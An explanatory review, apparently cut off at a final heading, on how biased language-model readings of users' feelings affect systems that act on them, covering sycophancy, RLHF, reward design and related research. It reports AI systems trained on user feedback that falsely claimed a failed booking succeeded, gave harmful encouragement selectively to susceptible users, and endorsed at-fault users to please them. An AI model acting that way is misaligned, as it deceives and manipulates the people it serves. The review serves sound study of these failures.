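# Bias in language models' readings of users' mental states when another system acts on them

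## How a language model's reading of a user steers another system

In some conversational systems, a language model infers what a person feels, knows or wants from what they have typed. A separate component then uses that inference to decide what the system does next, such as offering comfort, asking a question, explaining a step again or handing the conversation on. Researchers have built such systems for emotional support, tutoring, negotiation and health counselling. Some products work similarly. For example, ChatGPT can move a sensitive conversation to a different model.

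Developers have usually trained the model that makes the judgement for a different job, producing replies that people like. This training can leave habits such as agreeing with the user and avoiding friction. If those habits also affect its judgements about users, its errors will tend to lean in one direction, and a component that trusts the judgements will act on those errors.

### From a message to an action

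The labeller is the language model, or the particular call to it, that turns a conversation into a judgement about the user's state. It outputs a state label, which is either a word such as "distressed" or "confused", or a score from 0 to 1. The controller is the rule, learned policy or program that chooses an action based on the state label.

Suppose a student writes, "I did the exercise again. It's fine, I suppose." The labeller might return "confident" or "discouraged". A controller that sends confident students to the next topic will move on if the label is "confident" and go back over the exercise if it is "discouraged". If the controller receives only the label, the hesitation in "I suppose" can affect its choice only through that label.

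In *DialogXpert*, Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues (2025) built a fuller version for emotional support, tutoring and bargaining. In their worked example, the system plays a therapist whose patient describes a discovery involving a boyfriend and a best friend. The labeller has summed up the patient's turns as "disgust -> betrayed -> disoriented". A language model receives the conversation, this emotion history and a list of eight possible moves, and proposes four: reflect the patient's feelings, restate what the patient said, reassure, or ask a question. A small neural network then scores the four, and the system carries out the highest-scoring one.

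That network is the part that learns. For a situation s and an action a, it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action and continues well afterwards. After each turn, training moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ = 0.999 slightly discounts later rewards. The reward comes from another call to a language model, the critic, which judges whether the patient feels worse (−1), the same (−0.5) or better (0.5), or has resolved the problem (1). The critic's prompt also contains the emotion history. If the emotion labels drifted towards calm, they could therefore affect which action the system chooses and, separately, raise the critic's score for that action.

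Emotion labels improved the results in the original tests. With the Qwen 2.5 14B model, removing them lowered the success rate from 98.8% to 96.1% in emotional support and from 97.5% to 91.4% in bargaining, and conversations took longer. But a language model played the users, and another call to a language model judged success. Rakib and colleagues do not report how often the labels were right, so the improvement shows that the labels were useful in the simulation but not that they were accurate.

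The advantage also depends on the set-up. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran DialogXpert with GPT-5.5 and a different simulated user. It scored 0.603 on emotional support, against 0.601 for GPT-5.5 without a planner, and did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 without a planner in bargaining. This comparison tests the whole planner, so it does not isolate the effect of the emotion labels. Ma and colleagues also warn that the emotional and cognitive states in their simulator are not reliable estimates of real users' mental states.

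*FiSMiness* (2025), by Zhao, Gu and colleagues, describes an emotional support system built as a finite state machine, which moves through a fixed series of stages. A single Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on annotated support conversations, runs three times per turn, first to name the user's emotion, then to pick one of eight support strategies based on that emotion, and finally to write a reply that follows the strategy. In one annotated conversation, a person who hates their job but fears leaving it writes that finding another is now the frightening part. The emotion label is "Anxiety (intensity: 5)", the strategy is "Reflection of feelings", and the reply is "I can feel your pain just by chatting with you."

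One comparison in that work is relevant to whether the model's emotion labels were accurate, though it had a different purpose. GPT-4o judged pairs of replies, one based on the model's own label and the other on the emotion recorded in the dataset. It preferred the reply based on the model's label in 47% of pairs and the one based on the recorded emotion in 45%. The model's labels may have been mostly right, or the replies might have sounded just as good with wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues don't report how accurate the labels were, so the result fits either explanation.

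The labels available to a model also affect its readings. The eight emotions tabulated for the dataset are all negative, from anxiety (354 occurrences) and depression (334) down to nervousness (13). A model fine-tuned on this list is unlikely to answer "calm", so any bias toward calm would have to appear as a milder word or a lower intensity. DialogXpert, by contrast, lets the labeller use any word. Both systems also carry earlier labels into later turns, which could encourage label persistence, the tendency of a state label to stay the same after the user's state has changed.

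Newer systems keep the basic design. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a learned policy matches distorted thinking to techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The system in *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running estimate of how ready a counselling client is to change, and chooses its next move partly by the predicted effect on that readiness.

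### Why designers separate judgement from decision

A single model could read the message and produce a reply in one call. The main objection, which Sun (2026) raises in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, is that nobody can then see whether the assessment or the action went wrong. Sun instead proposes three explicit parts: a set of possible actions, a context containing the signals relevant to the choice, and a decision function that always returns the same action for the same context.

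Sun tested the idea on tasks that involve no judgement of feelings. In one, a small language model had to decide whether the passages it had retrieved were enough to answer a question or it should search again. On questions where another search would have found the answer, the model succeeded less than 15% of the time when it assessed the passages and chose what to do in a single call. In 64% of its failures, it correctly wrote that the answer was missing from the passages but stopped anyway. When the same model only estimated whether the passages were enough, and a fixed threshold on that estimate determined whether to search again, the success rate rose above 85%.

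Keeping the modules separate also made one fault easy to repair. In a calendar task, a Llama 3 system often failed when the request left out a single detail. The logs showed that the estimator had correctly identified the duration as missing and the policy had correctly chosen to ask, but the question-writing module wrote a question about the start time instead. Sun restricted that module to the missing fields without changing the estimator or the policy, and success on those requests rose from 75% to 100%.

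These are good reasons to build systems this way, and they also apply to systems that respond to feelings. An auditor can read a rule such as "if distress is above 0.7, offer a human contact" and check that the program followed it. But the distress score can be wrong even if the rule is sensible and correctly applied. Sun says explicitly that exposing the signal does not remove its uncertainty. The retrieval experiment gives a small example of how the choice of signal can change a system's behaviour while the threshold stays fixed. On easy questions, where the first search had already found the answer, a signal based on textual similarity triggered about 1.1 further searches per question, compared with about 0.6 for the language model's estimate.

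Labels of people's mental states are also harder to check. Sun could compare each retrieval decision with the known answer to the question, but a log entry such as "calm, 0.8" has no known answer to compare it with. Tracing a failure to the labeller therefore requires a reference label, an independent judgement to check the state label against, such as the person's own report, an expert's rating or a recorded test answer.

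### Errors that cancel and errors that lean

Random errors largely cancel in an average over many users. For example, a labeller might score distress a little too high for one user and a little too low for the next, though each error can still matter to the person concerned. Systematic bias is error that tends in one direction. If the labeller's score is the true value plus b plus e, where b is constant and e varies around zero from case to case, then averaging over more of that labeller's scores shrinks the contribution of e but does not change b.

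For labels that are either present or absent, two rates describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the labeller flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 users are distressed, and a labeller flags 60 of them and 18 of the other 900, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 98%. Although it labels 942 of the 1,000 users correctly, it misses 40 of the 100 distressed users and flags only 78 users in total.

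Overall accuracy shows little about the direction of a system's errors. Luo and colleagues checked their system's reading of clients against annotated counselling sessions, using models of about 8 billion parameters. In 68.9% of turns, it correctly identified whether a client was not yet considering change, was considering it or was preparing for it. The errors in the other 31.1% might be spread evenly in both directions, or the system might regularly take clients to be readier than they are, and a planner would go wrong differently in each case.

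Some error is unavoidable because a user's text often does not make their mental state clear. Luo and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks". The user may be worried about side effects, pleased with progress or thinking of stopping. With so little evidence, a labeller assumes what it treats as the usual case, so a habit from another setting, such as conversation, could have the most influence here. But a lean towards one reading is not by itself evidence of a conversational habit, because a cautious threshold, unrepresentative training examples or a narrow list of labels could each produce one.

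### Sycophancy, smoothness and training on preferences

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when this makes its answers less accurate or candid. Many studies use the term more narrowly, to mean agreement with a user's mistaken belief. The broader definition also includes excessive praise, emotional validation and avoidance of pushback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) lists these subtypes but leaves them out of its analysis.

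A preference for conversational smoothness, meaning exchanges without friction, could lead a language model to favour labels such as "calm" or "satisfied". *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025), a study of technical-support chats, treats friction as evidence that two speakers have lost track of what they both take to be known. A model that ignores friction when labelling users therefore misses some of the best evidence that a user is confused.

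Sycophancy and smoothness can push a label in different directions. If a distressed user writes "I'm fine", both make the label "calm" more likely, sycophancy because the user said so and smoothness because it is the easier reading. If a user says everything is hopeless after a mildly bad day, sycophancy makes the model more likely to accept that description, while smoothness makes it more likely to choose a milder one. Labels that simply match what users say about themselves would point to sycophancy, whereas labels milder than users' own words would point to smoothness.

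Both habits could arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from the comparisons to score replies, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies that score highly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

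Shapira and colleagues work out when this preference grows into a stronger habit. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the user has said something false. Let p be the original probability of agreeing, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average multipliers for agreeing and for correcting replies. The probability of agreeing after training is

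p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

The rate of agreement rises only if m₁, the multiplier for agreeing replies, is larger than m₀, the multiplier for other replies, and it always rises in that case. If the model originally agreed 30% of the time and m₁ is twice m₀, the rate rises to 46%. If it originally agreed 1% of the time, the same multipliers raise the rate to about 2%. The increase in percentage points is largest when the original model's replies were split fairly evenly between agreeing and not agreeing, as they often are when a user's feelings are unstated.

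Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

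Preference training does not always make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell when they optimised replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Some of the sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributes to it.

All this evidence comes from people comparing replies addressed to a user. Nobody was rating a hidden one-word verdict such as "frustrated", so whether the habit carries over to that verdict would have to be tested separately.

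### Three ways a conversational preference could reach a label

The path is shortest when the same model talks to the user and labels the user's state in one context. DialogXpert's published prompts, for example, cast the model as a therapist and ask it in a single call for the patient's emotion in one word and then for a reply. The model therefore chooses the label while playing a therapist whose goal is to help the patient, with the therapist's earlier reassurances in its context, which may favor "relieved" over "still upset". If this setup causes a bias, the bias should shrink when the model labels the same transcript in a separate call as an outside observer.

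Designers can put the labelling in a separate call and still use a preference-trained model for it. This changes the instructions but not the model's parameters, so any general inclination towards agreeable readings would remain. FiSMiness comes close to this arrangement because it identifies the emotion in a separate step, although the same model later writes the reply, and fine-tuning on annotated conversations may have weakened any such inclination. A bias from preference training should be smaller in a version of the model from before that training, provided that version can do the task.

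Training on users' reactions could also bias the labels. If a system is rewarded whenever users seem content, and that reward also trains the labeller, labels that lead to well-received actions will become more common whether or not they are true. For example, a student who dislikes reviewing old material may respond better to a tutor that labels them "confident" and moves on. DialogXpert avoids this source of bias because only its scoring network learns. The nearest published example is *EmoLLM* (2026), which trains a model's reasoning about a user's emotions with rewards that depend partly on how a simulated user responds. Other parts of its reward score the quality of the reasoning, which may limit the effect. This kind of bias should grow as training continues, and could appear in a labeller that began without it.

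A system might combine all three or show no conversational bias. The labeller in *Aura* (2026) is a neural network that estimates seven basic emotions from webcam images and passes the result to a policy that adjusts a language model's replies. It has had no conversational training, so it has no obvious way to acquire a preference for agreeable talk. It can still be biased, for instance if it mistakes polite smiles for happiness.

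## What theory and simulation say about acting on biased labels

In a calculation or simulation, researchers set the user's true state, so they can trace how a wrong label affects the action and measure the resulting harm. However, they usually assume the labelling errors rather than observe them, so these studies show how labels affect actions but provide little evidence about whether real labellers are biased.

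### Why the more accurate labeller can do more harm

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 users were distressed. Suppose a controller offers help whenever the label is "distressed". The labeller in that example, here called B, leans towards "calm", with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98. Labeller A scores 0.90 on both. Missing a distressed user causes 20 units of harm, and a false alarm causes 1.

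| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed users flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Distressed users missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Correct labels | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Total cost | 290 | 818 |

B gets more labels right than A because nine in ten users are not distressed, and its 72 fewer false alarms outnumber its 30 extra misses. But B is the better choice only if a miss is less than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, A is better, and B barely improves on using no labeller and offering help to all 1,000 users, which would produce 900 false alarms and no misses.

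Signal-detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two possible causes of B's misses: poor discrimination, which means giving distressed and calm users similar scores, and a strict criterion, which means requiring a very high score before outputting "distressed". In the standard model, the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and discrimination is d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A's d′ is 2.56 and B's is 2.31, so B separates the two groups almost as well as A does, and most of its cost comes from its strict criterion. If a designer lowered B's criterion until it flagged 90 distressed users, B would raise about 137 false alarms and the cost would fall from 818 to 337.

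That repair works only if B outputs a score. If B outputs only a word, a designer who knows its error rates can still calculate from its 78 flags that 100 users are distressed, but cannot tell which of the 922 users labelled "calm" are the 40 it missed.

### Learning from labels whose errors average zero

Some controllers learn from outcomes instead of following a fixed cut-off. These are often modelled as contextual bandits. In each round, the controller gets information about the situation (the context), picks an action and receives a reward. Over many rounds, it learns which action suits each context.

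Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023), in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context*, studied what happens when the context is itself a prediction. One of their motivating cases is Sense2Stop, a study of people giving up smoking, in which a model estimated from wearable sensors whether each person was stressed and passed the estimate to the algorithm that chose interventions. In their model, the reward for action a is

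r = θₐ·x + η,

where x is the true context, θₐ describes how the reward for that action depends on the context, and η is random noise. The controller never observes x. It observes x̃ = x + ε, where ε is the prediction error.

Ordinary regression of r on x̃ gives the wrong θₐ, even with unlimited data. Substituting x = x̃ − ε gives r = θₐ·x̃ + (η − θₐ·ε). The estimate is right only if the term in brackets is unrelated to x̃, but both contain ε. When x̃ is unusually high, an upward error is usually part of the reason, so the reward is less extreme than x̃ suggests and the fitted slope is too flat, which statisticians call attenuation. With a single context variable and no choice of action, the estimate approaches θ·m/(m + σ²), where m is the average of x² and σ² is the variance of the error. If m and σ² are equal, the controller learns half the true effect.

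The textbook correction subtracts σ² from the denominator. Guo and colleagues show that this fails once a policy is choosing actions. A controller that comforts users whenever their distress score is high will comfort many people whose score was high by mistake, so among the comforted users the errors no longer average zero. Their estimator therefore gives each round the weight q(a)/π(a | x̃), where π(a | x̃) is the probability with which the controller took the action given the score it saw, and q(a) is the probability under a reference policy that ignores the score. The weights undo the selection. The estimate for action a is then

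θ̂ₐ = (M − V)⁻¹ · C,

where M is the weighted average of x̃x̃ᵀ over the rounds with that action, C is the weighted average of x̃r, and V is the average error variance multiplied by q(a).

Guo and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward lost compared with a benchmark policy that sees the true context. They prove that, over T rounds, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3). If the benchmark must also try each action with some minimum probability, as clinical trials often require, the bound improves to about T^(1/2). In both cases, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Under the first bound, the limit on this average falls roughly tenfold between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds.

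These bounds also require errors too small to change which action looks best to someone who knows every θₐ. Guo and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. The true context is 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, and the best action depends on its sign. The observed context is 1 or −1 and has the correct sign 60% of the time. Its errors average zero, yet a controller given both reward parameters still picks the wrong action in 40% of rounds. Each mistake reduces the reward by 0.4, so the average loss is 0.16 per round, however long the controller runs.

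In a synthetic test of 50,000 rounds with moderate error in the context, the corrected algorithm lost about 0.21 per round, compared with 0.77 for Thompson sampling and 0.72 for UCB, another standard method. A second simulation used data from HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, and added noise to a measure of how burdened participants were by earlier messages. The correction also helped in most of these settings, but UCB did better when the context was nearly exact and the rewards were very noisy.

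All of this assumes that ε averages zero. A labeller biased towards "calm" breaks that assumption, because its output is x̃ = x + b + ε with b below zero, and knowing the variance of ε is not enough to find b. Guo and colleagues leave biased predictions to future work. Designs for emotion-aware systems often make the same assumption. For instance, *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a simulation in which the sensed emotion equals the true emotion plus bell-shaped noise centred on zero.

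A constant bias is not always harmful. If the labeller understates everyone's distress by 0.2, and the controller learns from rewards that do not come from the labeller, it can learn to offer help at a score of 0.5 instead of 0.7. A fixed rule of "help above 0.7" would not adjust. A bias that varies between users is harder to correct. Suppose the labeller understates distress by 0.3 when people joke about their troubles and is accurate for everyone else. A joking user whose true level is 0.8 then gets the same score as a plain-spoken user whose true level is 0.5. If the controller receives only the score, any threshold it learns will be too high for the first user or too low for the second.

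### Wrong guesses about stress in a simulated health programme

*Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) simulates the full chain from inferred state to action to outcome in a health programme that sends messages encouraging people to walk. At each of up to 50 time steps, the participant is either stressed or not, with equal probability, and the controller can send nothing, a general message or a message tailored to one of the two states. A general message adds up to 50 walking steps, and a correctly tailored one adds up to 200. Each message makes later ones less effective because the participant gets used to them. A wrongly tailored message adds no walking steps and raises the risk of dropping out by 0.4. The participant leaves when that risk reaches 1.

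The controllers received the most reward when their information about stress was perfect. Total reward fell by about half as the error rate of the inferred state rose to about 40%. This happened with both DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly.

Passing on the probability of stress, rather than only the more likely state, recovered some of the loss. At an error rate of 17%, DQN gained about 760 steps per episode and REINFORCE about 510. The advantage remained statistically significant up to an error rate of about 30% and disappeared at 41%. REINFORCE often sent nothing in uncertain cases when it received probabilities. With only the more likely state, it sent more tailored messages in those cases, and more participants dropped out.

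This experiment used a simulated classifier, not a language model. Stress and calm were equally common, and the classifier was equally likely to mistake either for the other, so its errors were not biased. Its probabilities were also correct, because Karine and colleagues computed them from the same distribution that produced the errors. A biased labeller might report "calm, 0.95" for many distressed people, and a controller that holds back only when the probability is near 0.5 would not hold back in those cases.

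### A language model that can veto a message

Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, added a language model to this kind of simulation. They extended *StepCountJITAI* (2024), a public version of the walking simulator, with a second hidden state for whether the participant can currently walk. A participant who cannot walk takes no steps, and any message sent to them raises the risk that they drop out.

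Their method, LLM4TS, has two stages. First, a Thompson sampler proposes an action. For each possible action, it keeps a probability distribution over the weights that predict the reward, draws one set of weights from each distribution and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The sampler has no information about the participant's ability to walk. If it proposes a message, a language model reads the participant's latest description of how they are, an outline of the programme and some recent history, then either lets the message through or vetoes it, in which case the system sends nothing that day.

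The method earned clearly more reward than the Thompson sampler alone when participants had a 30% chance per day of becoming unable to walk. The difference was much smaller when the chance was 5%. Karine and Marlin also varied how much an unwelcome message raised the risk of dropping out. The scenario they examined most closely had a 30% daily chance of becoming unable to walk and quick recovery. In that scenario, when the increase in dropout risk was large, no participant completed the 50 days under the sampler alone. When the increase was small, everyone completed the trial, and the veto helped by giving participants a rest from messages. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) describes an earlier version of the simulation, in which the median total reward in one such scenario was 919.9 with the language model and 622.5 without it.

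Llama 3 70B made the right decision in 99.9% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 91.8% and Llama 3 8B in 88.1%. The two smaller models mostly erred by blocking messages to people who could walk, yet Llama 3 70B earned less reward in the full simulation. Karine and Marlin suggest that the Thompson sampler, which considers only immediate reward, sends too many messages, so extra vetoes let participants recover their responsiveness. If so, the bias towards "don't send" partly offset a fault in the sampler, and the same bias would have reduced reward under a better controller.

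One failure in the earlier version came from the description "I'm dealing with anxiety", which ChatGPT had supplied as a reason for being unable to walk. The language model allowed the message on the grounds that the user was anxious and a tailored message could help. This was a mistake under the simulator's rules, though many anxious people can walk and some would welcome the suggestion. Karine and Marlin report that such ambiguous descriptions appeared in fewer than 6% of time steps, so they lowered the average only slightly.

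The descriptions limit what the test can show about real users. ChatGPT wrote 500 for people who could not walk and 500 for people who felt fine, and when Karine and Marlin read 100 of them without seeing the intended state, they classified every one correctly. A simulated participant therefore writes "I feel great" only when it is true. Real people also say they are fine when they are not, which is where sycophancy would do the most harm. The ability to walk is also more definite than a feeling, and "I twisted my ankle" leaves little to infer. (Language models that play students raise a similar problem for tests of tutoring systems.)

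### Labels that lag behind the user

Label persistence delays action even if the labeller isn't biased toward any label. Suppose a calm user becomes distressed, and on each turn after the change the labeller keeps its old label with probability 0.8. If the distress continues until the label changes, the label is wrong for four turns on average. If the distress lasts only five turns, the labeller has a 33% chance of missing it entirely, and on average 2.7 of the five turns are labelled wrongly.

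This fault may not show up in averages at all. If the labeller is equally slow to notice that the user has calmed down, it will wrongly report "distressed" for an average of 2.7 turns after the distress has ended. The record then contains the right number of distressed turns, but the controller starts and stops offering comfort too late. Conversational smoothness could make the delays unequal. If the labeller keeps "calm" with probability 0.8 but "distressed" with probability 0.5, it reports about three distressed turns for every five that occur.

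The harm from a delay depends on how quickly mistakes add up. In LLM4TS's harsher setting, each message sent to someone who cannot walk raises the risk of dropping out by at least 0.4, so three such messages are enough to make a participant leave. If a label took four days to change, the participant could leave before it was corrected. Karine and Marlin did not test this, because their simulator issues a new description whenever the ability to walk changes. Their language model therefore always has an up-to-date description, whereas a labeller in a conversation may have to detect the change from a few words that contradict its own earlier label.

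### When the error depends on the action

In the walking simulations, the reward is a step count, which the labeller cannot distort. Many conversational systems have no such measure, so they use a judgement of the user's state as the reward, as DialogXpert does with its critic. The label then determines both what the controller does and what it learns.

Suppose a controller can answer an upset user with comfort or with a gentle challenge. Comfort helps 40% of users and a challenge helps 50%. The labeller is accurate after a challenge but over-reports recovery by 15 points after comfort. The labelled success rates are therefore 55% for comfort and 50% for a challenge, so the controller learns to comfort everyone and helps ten fewer people in every hundred than if it challenged everyone.

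A modest labelling error is enough to reverse the ranking. Of every 100 comforted users, 60 are no better. If a quarter of those 60 write something like "thanks, that's kind" and the labeller labels their politeness as recovery, the labels overstate recovery by 15 points. Overstating it by the same amount after both replies would leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking reverses when the difference between the two errors exceeds the true difference between the replies, which is 10 points here.

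More data strengthens the controller's evidence for the wrong answer. A gap of five points could easily be chance after 100 conversations of each kind, but after 10,000 of each, it is about seven times its standard error.

A common training technique leaves this error in place. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) trains a dialogue system on a simulated user's next emotion, scored +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The method generates several replies to the same message and rewards each according to how its score compares with the others. This comparison removes any error that affects all the replies equally, such as a tendency to read one user as cheerful, but not an error that favours one kind of reply. In the invented example, comfort would still score 2.5 points above the average of the two replies and a challenge 2.5 points below.

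Analysing the labels alone cannot reveal the problem either. If comfort helped 55% of users and the labeller were accurate, the controller would receive the same labels as in the example, but comfort would be the right choice. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) extends this argument to a system with many evaluators. Each evaluator reports the true reward plus noise and a bias that can depend on the context and the action. If honest evaluators are a minority in some contexts, the system cannot identify the honest group, and in the worst case a fixed fraction of its decisions in those contexts stays wrong, even if it uses the average or median of the reports.

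The printed proof has a gap. It compares two worlds in which the honest evaluators' reports differ but the biased evaluators' reports stay the same, so a learner could tell the worlds apart. The result still holds if two equal-sized groups disagree and swap roles, with the first group honest in one world and the second in the other.

A system can learn to act correctly on biased labels if it can occasionally check them against the truth. In a simulation by Ghasemi and Crowley, two of ten evaluators were honest, three were honest only in some contexts, and five gave every action a score near 1. Standard learning kept making mistakes at a steady rate, and using the median score was worse. An algorithm recovered the right policy by checking a random sample of rounds against the true reward and learning from those checks when to trust each evaluator. It worked when it checked about 5% of rounds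 and failed below about 1%. The test was entirely synthetic and assumed that the checks were informative. Checking even 5% of labels such as "feels better" would require a source other than the labeller.

### Training on simulated feelings

Several groups have trained language models with a simulated user's emotion as the reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a language model play people seeking support. After each reply, the simulator reasoned about how the person would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark built from the same kind of simulated user.

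During training, the model came to use much more praise and empathy, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. One would expect the same change if the simulator responded better to comfort than to help with the problem, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. By default, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and evaluation, so learning to exploit a quirk in how it simulated emotional reactions would have raised the test score too. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports such a problem in training for practical tasks, where an agent trained with one low-variety user simulator earned increasing reward but performed worse when a different model simulated the user.

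In these simulators, the emotion score determines how the simulated user feels, so it cannot be inaccurate in the way an ordinary state label can. The same is true in *EIBench* (2026), which tracks the user's negative emotion and trust in the model separately and combines them into a training reward. Such experiments therefore show what a model learns when it is rewarded for a user's apparent feelings, but they do not measure how accurately anyone reads those feelings.

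Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, used RLVER's set-up to test, under controlled conditions, what a model learns from such a reward. In RLVER's pool of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied this share from 0 to 50%, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mix, and gave each resulting model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half the writers to be at fault.

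The untrained model endorsed about 34% of the writers at fault, meaning it told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking the model to say if they were wrong did not measurably reduce the rise for at-fault writers, which was 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

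The trained models distinguished the two groups of writers as well as before or slightly better, but their criterion for endorsement fell, so writers who were not at fault also received more endorsement. Labeller B has the same kind of fault, a misplaced threshold with the ability to distinguish cases intact, although Zhang and colleagues measured replies rather than state labels. Penalising endorsement during training gave inconsistent results across runs.

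Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater could not see what the user privately wanted, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Increasing the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% still raised endorsement of at-fault writers who asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. But the rater saw the simulated users' reactions, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotion scores. A second judge therefore gives little protection if it relies on the same signs of satisfaction.

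In these experiments, the policy can go wrong even when the label is accurate. A simulated user who wants validation does feel better after getting it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a starker case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, an error that the user could not see prevented the model from booking a ticket. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users who believed it gave good ratings. A "satisfied" label would have been accurate for those users at the time.

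Better information about users can make a model's behaviour more selective. In a therapy-like task, Williams and colleagues made only some users responsive to harmful encouragement and hinted at this in their backgrounds. Even when only 2% of users were responsive, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model endorsed at least 96% of the users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. A controller rewarded for approval could likewise use an accurate label such as "wants reassurance" to select which users to treat this way.

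## Experiments that change whether the person judged is the person addressed

If a language model judges people too kindly because it is talking to them, the bias should shrink when it thinks the same person is someone other than the user. Researchers can test this by keeping a text fixed and changing who the model thinks wrote it. Most such tests record only the model's reply, but a few record its judgement of what someone believes or will do, which is closer to labelling a user's mental state.

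### The same post as a stranger's and as the user's own

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The study tested seven models on 200 accounts of personal conflicts from the Reddit forum AmItheAsshole and 400 posts from TrueUnpopularOpinion, where people post views they expect others to reject. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

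Each model first judged the post as a stranger's, commenting on the narrator's actions or on an anonymous person's opinion in response to five differently worded prompts. The majority verdict counted as the model's independent judgement. The model then received the same post as a user's message, with no instruction, and replied once. In one example, a juror recognises the defendant as someone unpleasant from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the other jurors during deliberations. The model calls this highly unethical and potentially illegal when asked about the narrator, but tells the juror that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

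GPT-4.1 labelled the stance of every response. For the conflicts, it recorded whether the response implied that the writer had acted wrongly. For the opinions, it chose between agreement, partial agreement, disagreement and "neither" (no position taken). Three expert annotators checked 70 responses from each set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with one another was 0.72 for the conflicts and 0.82 for the opinions. GPT-4.1's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.78 for the conflicts and 0.76 for the opinions.

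All seven models were more lenient towards the user than towards a stranger. Llama found the writer at fault in 175 of the 200 conflicts when it judged a stranger, but in 81 of those (46.3%) its reply to the user did not find fault. It criticised the user in only one of the 25 conflicts where it had not faulted the stranger. Claude changed least, omitting 52 of its 188 critical judgements (27.7%) and adding none. GPT-5 omitted 40.6%. Rewording the question about the stranger changed the verdict only about 6% of the time for Llama and 3% for Claude, so chance variation explains little of the difference.

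These percentages compare each model with itself, so they can't be used to rank the models by candour. Even after withholding 52 judgements, Claude implied fault in 136 of its 200 replies to users, whereas Qwen faulted only 116 of the same people when it judged them as strangers. The percentages also don't show which verdict was right. When judging the narrators as strangers, the models found between 58% and 94% of them at fault, so some models must have been too harsh or too lenient even then.

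The comparison also changes the task along with the person judged, since only the prompt about the stranger includes an instruction to evaluate. The model may have left out some criticism because it was not told to give any, or because it inferred that someone telling their own story wanted support. A sympathetic reply with no verdict counts as finding no fault, so the conflict results cannot distinguish replies that gave no judgment from replies that judged the user not at fault.

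The opinion posts have a "neither" label, so they can show when a model takes no position rather than moving toward agreement. Models rarely or never changed disagreement to full agreement. Llama changed 46.8% of its disagreements to partial agreement and 39.5% of its partial agreements to full agreement. GPT-5 often took no position instead, in 23.5% of the cases where it had partly agreed and 17.6% of those where it had disagreed.

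### Telling the model how the user feels

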